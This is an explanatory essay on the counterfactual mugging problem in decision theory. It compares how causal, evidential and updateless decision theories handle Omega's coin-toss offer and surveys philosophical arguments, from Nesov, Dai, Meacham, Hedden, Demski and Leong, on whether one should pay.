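# Counterfactual mugging and the costs of updateless decision-making

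## The problem and the concepts it uses

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. You lose a coin toss, and a being that can predict your behavior asks you for money. You gain nothing by paying, but if you had won the toss, the being would have given you a much larger sum, provided it predicted that you would pay after losing. Decision theorists use the case to distinguish theories that agree about most ordinary choices, because planning to pay looks best before the toss, but refusing looks best once you have lost.

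The problem got its name on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making that has hosted much of the discussion since. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post that introduced it appeared on March 19, 2009, soon after the forum opened.

### Nesov's case

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a visit from Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a predictor that can work out what you would do even in a situation that never arises. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin came up tails, it is asking you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. The tails case, which you are in, is the losing branch, and the heads case is the reward branch.

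Nesov adds several conditions, each of which rules out an easy answer. Omega is completely honest, so you cannot refuse on the grounds that it is lying about the coin or the offer. Nothing else in the world depends on your answer. The deal is unique and you will never see Omega again, so paying will not improve your reputation or get you better treatment next time.

You also had no chance to commit yourself, because you first heard of the game after the coin had landed. If you had known in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega. If you then lost the toss, you would pay Omega $100 to avoid losing $1,000, and there would be no puzzle.

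Some readers believe that quantum physics implies many parallel worlds, in some of which a copy of you saw heads and collected the money. In a postscript, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all such worlds, so you cannot justify paying by pointing to a richer copy of yourself.

The puzzle comes from two short sums. The first judges the matter ex ante, meaning from before the toss:

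- Paying when asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.
- Refusing when asked: $0, since no money changes hands in either branch.

The second sum judges it from where you now stand, with the coin showing tails. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. Both use dollars as a direct measure of how much you value an outcome, as is usual in this literature. They differ only in the probability of heads, and decision theories disagree about which probability should guide the choice.

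### Priors, policies and updating

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possibilities before taking some observation into account. Here the prior is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The standard rule for learning from an observation is conditioning, in which the agent drops every possibility the observation excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. The new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e is P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e). Once you see tails, the probability of heads goes from 0.5 to 0 and that of tails from 0.5 to 1, which is the only reason the $10,000 disappears from the second sum.

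A policy is a rule for what to do after each observation the agent might make. Policies can be very long, but in Nesov's case you act only if the coin lands tails, so the only two to consider are paying if asked and refusing if asked.

An updateful agent conditions on everything it has observed and then takes the act that is best by its current probabilities. An updateless agent finds the policy that is best by the prior and then follows it, whatever it has observed. The updateless agent knows that the coin landed tails and uses that knowledge to look up which part of its policy applies, but not to change how much weight it gives each branch.

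### Why the two standard theories refuse

The two leading theories of rational choice are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). As Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe them in *Functional Decision Theory*, a CDT agent asks which of her available acts would cause the best outcome, while an EDT agent asks which act she would be most glad to learn she had taken.

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who has been right 99% of the time predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because she treats her choice as evidence of what it holds. On that basis, taking it alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000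 on average, against $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both, because her choice can't change what the predictor has already put in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it holds.

The EDT agent also refuses to pay Omega. Paying is strong evidence that Omega would have predicted that she pays, but that prediction only affects her money in the reward branch, and after conditioning on tails she gives that branch a probability of zero. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the same effect in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent who can see the million takes both boxes, because her choice no longer tells her anything about what is inside. The CDT agent has a simpler reason to refuse Omega, since paying can't change how the coin landed.

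| Theory | What the agent compares after seeing tails | Paying | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | What each act causes, with heads at probability 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| EDT | What each act is evidence for, with heads at probability 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Updateless decision theory (UDT) | How each policy does, with heads at probability 0.5 | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |

MacDermott and colleagues also point out that comparing policies instead of acts changes almost nothing if the agent still conditions on what she has seen. Once she sets the probability of heads to zero, "pay if asked" is worth −$100 and "refuse if asked" is worth $0, just as when she compares the acts themselves. To act as she would have committed herself to act, she has to choose a policy and also calculate its expected value without conditioning on the observation.

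Both CDT and EDT agents would have taken the deal at some earlier time. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the forum's wiki, works out when. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by scanning you and running a simulation of you. Before the scan, a CDT agent would gladly commit to paying, since the commitment would cause the simulated copy to pay too. After the scan she would decline, even if nobody had yet revealed the coin: the prediction is fixed by then, and a promise to pay has an expected cost of $50 and no effect on the reward. An EDT agent would still commit at that point, because she regards her own decision as evidence of what the simulation does. Once she sees tails, she refuses as well. (All this assumes that she is sure she is not herself the simulation.)

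An agent is dynamically consistent if, at every later point, it carries out the plan it made earlier. CDT and EDT agents are dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging. So is a person who sets an early alarm in the evening and silences it in the morning, but for a different reason. The sleeper's preferences changed as the reward of staying in bed came closer, whereas the person facing Omega wants money as much as before and has only learned how the coin landed.

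LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging reports general agreement that anyone who can commit in advance should do so. People disagree about what to do if you never had the opportunity, as in Nesov's case.

### Updateless decision theory

When Nesov published the problem, nobody on the forum had a worked-out theory that implied you should pay. That July, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) listed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* among the problems he could not solve, with the stakes raised to $1,000 and $1,000,000. He was confident that you should pay, but by the time Omega asks, you already know you will not get the million. He had no formal way to make a decision depend on probabilities the agent has since abandoned.

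The following month, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a way to do it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which others later named updateless decision theory. Dai pictures the agent as a program that has preferences over how a range of possible worlds turns out. When it receives an input, it chooses the output that would lead to the best results across all of those worlds, at their original weights. It never sets a world's weight to zero because of what it has seen. A world drops out of the comparison only if the agent's output makes no difference there.

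Counterfactual mugging is Dai's first example. The agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with $0 in the losing branch and $10,100 in the reward branch, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. The difference between the averages is $4,950, which is Nesov's figure. The result depends on Omega's skill at prediction, because the agent has to judge that its paying makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment.

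Dai's first version chose a separate output for each input, which could leave an agent with less money than it could have had. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows you the result and lets you choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what you would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and gives you nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that makes these choices separately may pick $10 because it expects its simulated counterpart to pick $10. In February 2010 Dai therefore revised the theory so that the agent chooses its whole policy at once. The agent then chooses $20 on either result, because that is clearly the best policy. UDT now usually refers to this version or to theories built on the same idea.

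### Who receives the gain

Counterfactual mugging is often grouped with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, but in those two the person choosing can still share in the gain. Someone who leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem nearly always gets $1 million. In Yudkowsky's version of the hitchhiker case, you are dying of thirst in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces will take you to town only if you are really going to pay him $100 when you arrive. Once in town you have nothing more to gain from paying, but if you do pay, you are alive because you are someone who pays. A person who pays Omega in the losing branch is just $100 poorer. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski says that the gain goes to other possible selves, whom the person choosing no longer believes in. Whether there is a gain, and how large it is, depends entirely on the prior.

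### A card game with the same structure

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent problem that needs neither Omega's strange offer nor a superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card at random, either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is Low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. Under this scoring rule, he does best by stating his honest opinion. They play once. Bob sits in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

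Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says p = 0 and she loses nothing, which is her best possible result. If she hides it, she loses something and has no second round in which to win it back, so showing the card seems obviously right.

But if Alice is someone who shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so she would lose a full dollar when she draws a High card. If she hides both High and Low cards, Bob can't tell which one she has, says p = 0.5, and she loses 25 cents whichever she draws. Before the draw, her expected loss is 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents if she shows Low cards and 25 cents if she hides both.

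The Low card is the losing branch, where Alice gives up 25 cents she could have kept. The High card is the reward branch, where being the sort of player who hides Low cards saves her 75 cents. Bob has Omega's role, but he never asks her for anything. She faces the problem because she wants to be able to keep a secret. Outside the game, if a person says "no comment" only when the truth is embarrassing, others soon learn to infer the truth from it. To prevent this, she has to say it even when she has nothing to hide, which puts her at a slight disadvantage on those occasions.

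### Earlier versions

The idea is older than Nesov's post. In May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote on his blog about conversations with Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff had devised a rule under which you plan all your future decisions to maximize your expected utility now, and then stick to the plan. To show how odd the results could be, he imagined a traveler in ancient Greece who each day meets either a beggar or a god. The traveler can give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveler a gold coin, but only if he would have given the penny had he met a beggar instead. A selfish traveler who meets a beggar seems to have no reason to give, but von Korff's rule requires him to.

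Von Korff's traveler makes the trip every day, which makes the problem much easier. Over time, generous people would visibly do better than stingy ones. Von Korff observed that if people could get food in no other way, generosity would spread quickly. Nesov specifies that you meet Omega only once, so his problem lacks this reason to be generous.

A related dilemma appeared even earlier, in Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Yudkowsky describes it as a Newcomb problem in which you can see into the second box, and Omega fills that box only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind whether the box is full or empty. Omega is wrong 1% of the time, so you may have the right policy and still find the box empty. The policy then requires you to leave with nothing.

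The case raises the questions of whether a person who knows they are already in the losing branch should still act on the ex ante sum, and what disadvantages come with being an agent who does.

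## The argument that the better policy should be followed

The case for paying Omega rests on a short argument:

1. Before the toss, the policy of paying has a higher expected value than the policy of refusing.
2. Anyone able to commit to a policy at that point would commit to paying.
3. Having had no chance to commit should not change what it is rational to do.
4. So you should pay.

CDT and EDT agents can accept the first two premises, at least if they consider them early enough, and still refuse to pay. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise, and about whether an average taken before the toss should matter to someone who has seen how the coin landed.

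### The value of the policy before the toss

The first premise is mostly arithmetic. Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Some people object that this comparison makes no sense if Omega can predict the person choosing. On their view, someone whose every choice Omega can compute is just running a program, so she will pay or she won't, and it is pointless to tell her which policy is better.

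In a discussion on LessWrong, Abram Demski answers that anyone could build such a case on a computer. Programs playing Newcomb's problem would be fully predictable, but the ones that took only the opaque box would still end up with more money, so their programmer would have a good reason to write them that way. Each program also has to compute its answer, and in Demski's view a choice is just that computation. The same reply works for programs that play against Omega.

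A recent theorem might also seem to count against the first premise. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) compares theories by how well off a population would be, on average, if a policy-maker got everyone to follow a given theory. Sjölander proves that, on two assumptions, no theory does better than one that tells each agent to take the act that would turn out best for that agent. After the coin lands tails, that act is to keep the $100.

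The theorem assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses. It also assumes that a theory affects people's welfare only through the acts it leads them to perform, and predictors violate this second assumption. Sjölander points out that in Newcomb's problem, the way you decide can influence the prediction, which determines what is in the box. EDT does better there as long as switching people from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box prediction by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual amounts, that ratio is a tenth of a percentage point. Omega violates the assumption more clearly, because in the reward branch it pays you without your doing anything. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, so it neither supports nor undermines the first premise.

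### Planning when you foresee changing your mind

The second premise is that anyone able to commit would do so, but Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two meanings of "able to commit". It can mean that you have an extra act available that removes your later choice, such as leaving $100 with a friend who will give it to Omega if the coin lands tails. It can also mean that you have the willpower to make a plan and always carry it out.

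An extra act of this kind helps people who follow standard decision theory, but willpower doesn't. If, when the time came, an agent carried out a plan that her theory forbids, she would no longer be following the theory. So an EDT agent who hears about the game before the toss will leave the money with her friend, but she can't simply resolve to pay.

Philosophers and economists have studied this kind of difficulty in many other settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one where a series of choices serves your concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. People can approach such problems in different ways:

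- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that she will follow it.
- A sophisticated chooser first predicts what she will want to do at each later point. She discards any plan she would abandon and picks the best of those that remain.
- A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even if she would otherwise have preferred to do something else by then. Edward McClennen defended this approach in a 1990 book.

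Economists often apply the first two ideas to people who give too much weight to the present. *Sophisticated present bias* explains that two such people can be equally impatient and still choose differently, because only the sophisticated one foresees that she will give in to temptation.

Suppose now that Omega announces the game before the toss, and that you have no friend to hold the money.

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act after tails | Expected value before the toss |
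|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuse | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuse | $0 |
| Resolute | Pay | Pay | $4,950 |

The naive chooser gets nothing in the reward branch, because Omega predicts what she would actually do, whatever she intends. The sophisticated chooser also gets nothing, but she expects this. If somebody offered to bind her to paying Omega, she would pay up to $4,950 for it.

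The sophisticated chooser is a problem for the argument that you should pay in order to be dynamically consistent. She never plans to pay, so she is dynamically consistent even though she keeps her $100. To show that she is making a mistake, you would need the stronger claim that a rational agent acts as she would have bound herself to act, whether or not she could have bound herself.

Resolute choice doesn't quite supply this claim either. As Meacham describes them, the theories of McClennen, Michael Bratman and David Gauthier require you to stick to a plan or commitment that you have already made. In Nesov's case you have made none, so the third premise has to apply even without a prior plan or commitment.

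### When there was no chance to commit

Chris Leong, who has written several LessWrong posts about counterfactual mugging, gives a reason to think that the missing commitment matters more here than in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, you would like to have been committed to taking only one box, and if you take only one, you find that you were in effect committed all along. After tails in counterfactual mugging, you would like not to have been committed to paying Omega, and you find that you weren't if you refuse. The advice to act as though you had committed yourself is therefore attractive in Newcomb's problem, but here you have an obvious motive to ignore it.

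Leong also suggests a way to narrow the gap. Even if Omega arranged the game before you existed, you may have time before you learn of it to commit to paying in every such case. Anyone who does so is no longer in the position Nesov describes. The third premise is then needed only for people who had never thought about such cases before Omega appeared.

Those people can defend refusing with a well-known argument. In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that standard decision theory is not at fault when agents come to harm only because they can't bind themselves. In one of their examples, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. In Meacham's version, the whole apple is worth 1 unit to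 Eve, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden and loses 10 units.

No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and taking infinitely many, so whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she is better off accepting the one in front of her. She therefore accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after the first million pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

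Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve has done nothing irrational, because "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." To make this easier to accept, they imagine an infinite series of advisers making Eve's decisions for her, each in a separate cubicle and each deciding whether she should take one piece. Every adviser wants the best for her and knows that he can't influence the others. Each is right to recommend taking his piece, even though she is thrown out as a result of their combined recommendations.

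Meacham states the idea behind this defense as a general rule, the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Under this principle, the Omega case does not count against EDT at all. An EDT agent who could bind herself before the toss would do so and could expect $4,950, so she misses out only if she has no way to commit.

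CDT gets less protection. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent who can bind herself then takes both boxes, because nothing she does can cause a different prediction. Similarly, if Omega had settled its prediction before she existed, a CDT agent would see no point in committing herself to pay, however early she heard about the game. The second premise then fails for her, and she can't blame her losses on being unable to commit.

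Meacham then rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with a similar move in another debate. A man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death, a very reliable predictor, has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting for him there. CDT's advice is unstable, because once the man settles on one city he has reason to prefer the other. Some philosophers reply that the instability goes away if he can choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Meacham responds that the coin changes the problem, since it gives the man a 50% chance of surviving when before he had almost none. Likewise, a way of binding yourself is an extra option that changes the problem, and a theory's good results with that option don't make up for its bad results without it.

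He does accept a weaker principle: if *no* decision rule could avoid some bad result without binding, then no rule deserves blame for it. But some rules can avoid the results in question, and Meacham constructs one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It evaluates comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current degrees of belief, her current utilities and the acts available to her. The value of a strategy is

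CoEU(S) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : S) × iu(wᵢ)

Here iu(wᵢ) is the utility the agent initially assigned to possible world wᵢ, and ic(wᵢ : S) is the initial probability of that world on the supposition that she follows S. The supposition can be evidential, as in EDT, or causal, as in CDT. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for her current problem.

If her initial probabilities for heads and tails are 0.5 each, the formula puts paying ahead of refusing by the familiar $4,950, so she pays, as an updateless agent would. The theory asks for no willpower, foresight or earlier promise, so it applies even to someone whom Omega takes by surprise. (Meacham considers several candidates for the initial probabilities, and the choice among them affects when the theory tells you to pay.)

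A natural complaint is that a person should do what seems reasonable by her current beliefs, because her initial ones are out of date. Meacham finds it hard to turn this into an argument. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by your current beliefs, anyone who makes the complaint is assuming that standard decision theory is correct. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, then someone who follows the theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current beliefs. In his view, a decision rule is justified by how well its recommendations match our intuitions about cases.

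By that standard, the theory has more support in Eve's case than in Nesov's. Everyone, including Eve, agrees that she ends up badly. A person who refuses Omega after tails still has her $100 and has nothing to regret about her branch, and many people find refusing the natural response. Meacham also admits that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results. For example, suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. Any rule that rates a plan on the assumption that you will carry it out can lead to this kind of result.

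### Whether past plans have authority

Another way to reject the third premise is to deny that what you planned, or would have planned, affects what you should do now. Hedden (2012) defends a view of this kind in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. He holds that the requirements of rationality apply to a time-slice of a person, meaning the person as she is at one moment, and that what you ought to do depends only on what you believe and want at that moment.

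Hedden reaches this view by asking what should count as an option. An option must be something you can do and believe you can do. Suppose a hiker comes to a swollen creek that he can wade across, but he seriously doubts that he can. It would be odd to call him irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden adds that two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options, since otherwise people could not tell from their own point of view what they ought to do. He argues that only decisions meet all these conditions. Your options are therefore the decisions you can make now, and rationality neither requires nor forbids a series of acts spread over time.

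An example that Hedden takes from Derek Parfit shows how much this view permits. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman, a leftist, will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. He knows that by 60 he will be a convinced right-winger, able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to give to the side he then supports, regardless of what he does at the other age. The two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather have kept the money. Hedden says that each decision was rational if he couldn't control his later self, and compares the young man and the old one to two prisoners who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off as a result.

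The same reasoning lets Hedden accept the first two premises of the argument for paying and reject the third. If you hear about Omega's game before the toss and believe that you will stick to whatever you decide, you should decide to pay. If you then see tails and reconsider, you should refuse. The two decisions differ, but each was right given what you believed when you made it.

Refusing Omega is in one way easier to defend than the nobleman's two gifts. Hedden calls a sequence of acts tragic if, at every time, you would prefer to perform some other sequence. The nobleman's gifts fit this definition, but refusing does not, because once the coin has landed tails you prefer having refused. So a philosopher who thinks tragic sequences are a sign of irrationality could not criticize someone on that ground for keeping the $100.

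The time-slice view makes it harder to explain why some preferences are irrational. Imagine someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She starts with one of each and pays 10 cents for each of three swaps, after which she has the same three pies and 30 cents less. Many philosophers cite such losses as proof that her preferences are irrational. The time-slice view rules out this argument, so Hedden has to find a fault in the preferences themselves. He suggests that you can't have more reason to want apple than blueberry, more reason to want blueberry than cherry, and yet more reason to want cherry than apple. This difficulty doesn't help those who think you should pay Omega. Someone who refuses wants money both before and after the toss and correctly believes that the coin landed tails, so her preferences have no such fault.

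Philosophers still disagree about whether any requirements of rationality apply to a person over time. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, examines attempts to replace such requirements with rules for single moments that would produce the same pattern of belief over time.

### The charge of circularity

Leong also objects that the argument is circular, even if paying does better on average. He asks why a person who has seen tails should care about the average. The argument is meant to show that you should take into account a branch you know did not happen, on the grounds that agents who consider such branches do better on average. But the whole $4,950 advantage comes from the reward branch, and whether that branch is relevant is the point in dispute.

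He stresses that someone who refuses can accept all the facts, including that being a refuser would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. She just thinks that this has no bearing on what she should do now, and repeating it gives her no reason to change her mind.

In reply, Demski argues that it is the other side's argument that is circular. If you ask an EDT agent which way of deciding will be best in each future situation, judged by what she will believe when she is in it, she will answer EDT, because that is how EDT judges acts. Almost any theory could pass such a test, so passing it shows very little. Demski thinks you should ask which way of deciding looks best when you are choosing one. People study decision theory before they face the choices it is meant to guide, and at that stage heads and tails are both possible. You can't describe the problem without mentioning both,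 because if heads had never been possible, Omega would just be a stranger asking for $100.

Leong agrees about future cases and has no objection to committing in advance. But you can also imagine that Omega is in front of you now, the coin has already landed, and you never committed to anything. He says that thinking about a decision before you make it is different from thinking about it as if you didn't know the facts.

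Demski answers that you should treat the present case as you would a future one. He admits, though, that this doesn't settle what to do in any single case. An agent might refuse a few times before it learns to pay, and he thinks its response to one isolated request is more or less up to the agent. The clear mistake would be to keep refusing forever. Leong replies that he is asking about someone who meets Omega only once, so this sounds a lot like saying it is reasonable to refuse.

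Demski and Leong also disagree about whether an isolated case makes sense. Demski thinks an agent that faces one problem without any history has not yet learned how to reason, so almost any behavior could be reasonable. An agent that has learned something will generalize from similar situations, which works much like meeting Omega repeatedly. Leong thinks an agent could learn all it needs from trustworthy reports about other people and still face a problem only once.

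Demski makes a strong case that, before you know how the coin will land, you should adopt the policy of paying. But once you have seen tails, his reply gives you a reason to pay only if the policy that was best to adopt earlier still binds you. That assumption is very close to the third premise, so it can't also be used to defend that premise.

### Who gains from paying

Leong thinks that you should reason updatelessly, but he wanted an argument that doesn't rely on the average. He found one in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which LessWrong's reference entry *Counterfactual Mugging* credits independently to him and to a forum member called cousin_it. As Leong restates it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the opposite result. If you would pay after either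 result, you gain $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. If you consider only your own branch and treat what you would have done in the other as fixed, you refuse in both and get nothing. Leong takes this to show that considering only your own branch can go badly even by the standard of what happens in that branch. A commenter objected that you could pay here and still refuse in Nesov's case. Because you reason the same way after heads as after tails, if you pay after one result you would almost certainly have paid after the other, so paying here comes with a real $10,000. Leong accepted this and suggested a variant in which Omega asks for $200 after tails but still $100 after heads. You could then consistently pay the smaller amount and refuse the larger, so paying in one branch no longer guarantees that you would pay in the other. He suspected that you would then have to compare whole policies.

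Even in the uneven version, a person who would pay after either result makes a net gain of $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. In Nesov's case, anyone who pays after tails loses money. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls the first kind of case all-upside, meaning that deciding from an earlier standpoint is better for you in the situation you are in. It calls the second kind mixed-upside, meaning that you lose and a version of you in another branch gains.

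Demski's example of an all-upside case is a variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If she does this before choosing, she will take both boxes whatever the prediction is, and a predictor who knows this will leave the opaque box empty. If, before working out the prediction, she decides to take only the opaque box, she gets the million. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is also all-upside by his definition, while counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside.

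One reader suggested that in both types the gain goes to a different possible self. On this view, counterfactual mugging differs because you exist whatever you do, so refusing to pay Omega after tails won't make your own situation impossible. In the Newcomb variant, a different choice can mean that the situation you seem to be in never arises. Demski agreed, and said that both types of commitment rule out some possibilities, but that this is definitely an improvement in an all-upside case and a gamble in a mixed-upside case.

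The distinction weakens a common argument for paying, which is that updateless reasoning does well in other problems. Demski notes that a theory can get the all-upside cases right without ever paying Omega, and gives the proposal called asymptotic decision theory as an example. He thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would pay Omega but get the all-upside cases wrong. A theory can therefore do well in Newcomb's problem and still refuse to pay in Nesov's. Someone who cares only about her own branch has a reason to be updateless in the all-upside cases, but that reason doesn't apply when her branch only loses.

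### Wanting to become updateless

Some arguments for paying start from the fact that, before the toss, CDT and EDT agents would like to be people who pay. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so you can ask whether a decision theory recommends adopting itself. By Meacham's definition, a theory is self-recommending, given certain beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

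Meacham does not expect a good theory to recommend itself to everyone. Someone who knows how a coin landed, but expects to forget before she can bet on it, may reasonably want her future self to bet on the right side whatever she believes by then. Someone who expects her values to change may want her future self to ignore the new ones. An alcoholic may wish she could go to the bar and stick to a strategy of not drinking. Each of these people distrusts her later beliefs, values or self-control, but has no complaint about the theory.

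Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn by conditioning, keep the same values and follow the theory. Even for these agents, CDT and EDT sometimes fail to recommend themselves. An EDT agent takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but before seeing them she ranks that strategy below always taking one, which usually brings $1 million instead of $1,000. CDT fails in Eve's case, where it ranks taking the first 100 pieces and stopping above what a CDT agent would actually do. Both theories also fail in counterfactual mugging, provided that the CDT agent makes her assessment before Omega predicts. Meacham treats such failures as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another theory, and says that cohesive decision theory does better in this respect.

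It is less clear that this makes paying rational. Hedden points out that people with an inflated view of their own talents tend to be happier, more motivated and more successful. You might have good reason to want to lose your accurate view of your talents, but that doesn't make the accurate view irrational. In the same way, an agent who has not seen the coin can have an excellent reason to make herself updateless, because the change would be useful to her, but this doesn't settle whether paying is rational after tails.

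Demski doubts that there is a further question worth asking. He expects highly capable agents to change themselves, if they need to, so that they act as they would have committed to acting. He says this is the kind of decision-making to study if you want to understand such agents or become more like them. He is curious what else "the right decision theory" could refer to, but doesn't expect the answer to make him lose interest in this one. He adds that the change would last, because an updateless agent will judge paying to be the best choice even when Omega is asking for the money.

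However, an updateful agent's way of deciding is just as stable after the toss. Having seen tails, she judges that refusing is best and that becoming someone who pays would cost her $100 and gain her nothing. So this stability is no reason to prefer either type of agent.

Demski observes that what an agent knows when it makes itself updateless determines which requests it will later accept. If it already knows that it has lost a particular toss, it gives the reward branch no weight, and it will refuse to pay for that toss even after the change. So if you first think of becoming updateless when Omega is already asking for your money, you may have good reason to change how you respond to future requests, but no reason to pay this time.

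## Why many people would refuse, and other reasons to pay

Nobody appears to have published a poll or experiment on counterfactual mugging, so claims about what "most people" would do are only impressions, and they conflict. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the 2018 post *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”*, believes most people who hear the problem feel no temptation to pay, even though his version asks for only $5 and offers $1,000,000. Leong expects most people to say you should pay, because a 50% chance of $10,000 is an amazing deal for $100.

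In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, 31% of respondents accept or lean toward taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. We can't infer from this how many of them would pay Omega, since an EDT agent takes only the opaque box and still keeps her $100.

Some of the possible reasons for the urge to refuse are real objections to paying, while others depend on doubts that Nesov has ruled out.

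### Where the reluctance comes from

The most obvious reason to refuse is that the reward branch isn't real. Nesov's conditions strengthen this objection, so someone who refuses for this reason has understood the problem correctly.

"It isn't real" could still mean either that heads now has a probability of zero or that you don't care what happens in worlds your observations have excluded. One LessWrong commenter took the second view and concluded that he might as well have updated.

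*SUDT*, a 2014 LessWrong post on a simplified version of UDT, includes an example in which nobody's private interests are at stake. Omega tossed a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing tails, and it landed tails. You now choose whether Omega brings about a wonderful future for humanity or destroys the world. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought about the wonderful future only if it predicted that you would choose destruction after tails. Otherwise it would have destroyed the world.

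Choosing destruction is the better policy ex ante, because it leads to the wonderful future with probability 999 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the alternative. But a completely unselfish person who has conditioned on tails will still save the world she is in, so selfishness can't be the only reason people are reluctant to pay.

A reader objected that someone might care about good and bad futures only in worlds she inhabits. The post's author agreed that such a person should save the world she is in, since a decision theory takes a person's values as given, but doubted that people who refuse really have these values. To imitate updating, you would have to assign one fixed value to every outcome in which you never experience the situation you are deciding about. The size of that value makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, but it matters in problems where your choice determines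 whether you are ever conscious, and updating doesn't determine how large it should be.

Another possible reason to refuse is that you care especially about yourself as you now are. Philosophers call a value indexical if you need a word like "I", "here" or "now" to state it. In a comment on *SUDT*, Wei Dai argued that UDT has no room for values of this kind. If you copied a UDT agent, both copies would agree on how much the first copy's welfare matters compared with the second's. If you copied an ordinary selfish person, each copy would care more about itself. Dai thought that this kind of selfishness was strongly related to the intuition against paying, and it left him unsure whether UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly. He had raised related points in an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*

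Indexical values can explain why your view of the deal changes even though you want money as much as before. Before the toss, "money for me" includes money for the person you will be if the coin lands heads, but after tails it no longer does. Nesov's conditions don't affect this reason to refuse either, so the remaining dispute is about whether such values are justified. In the discussion of Dai's comment, one participant argued that an agent about to be copied could not coherently want each copy to care only about itself. Another replied that selfish copies might still find ways to cooperate, and that an agent might value being selfish. Dai has said that he is unsure whether indexical values are justified, but that humans seem to have them.

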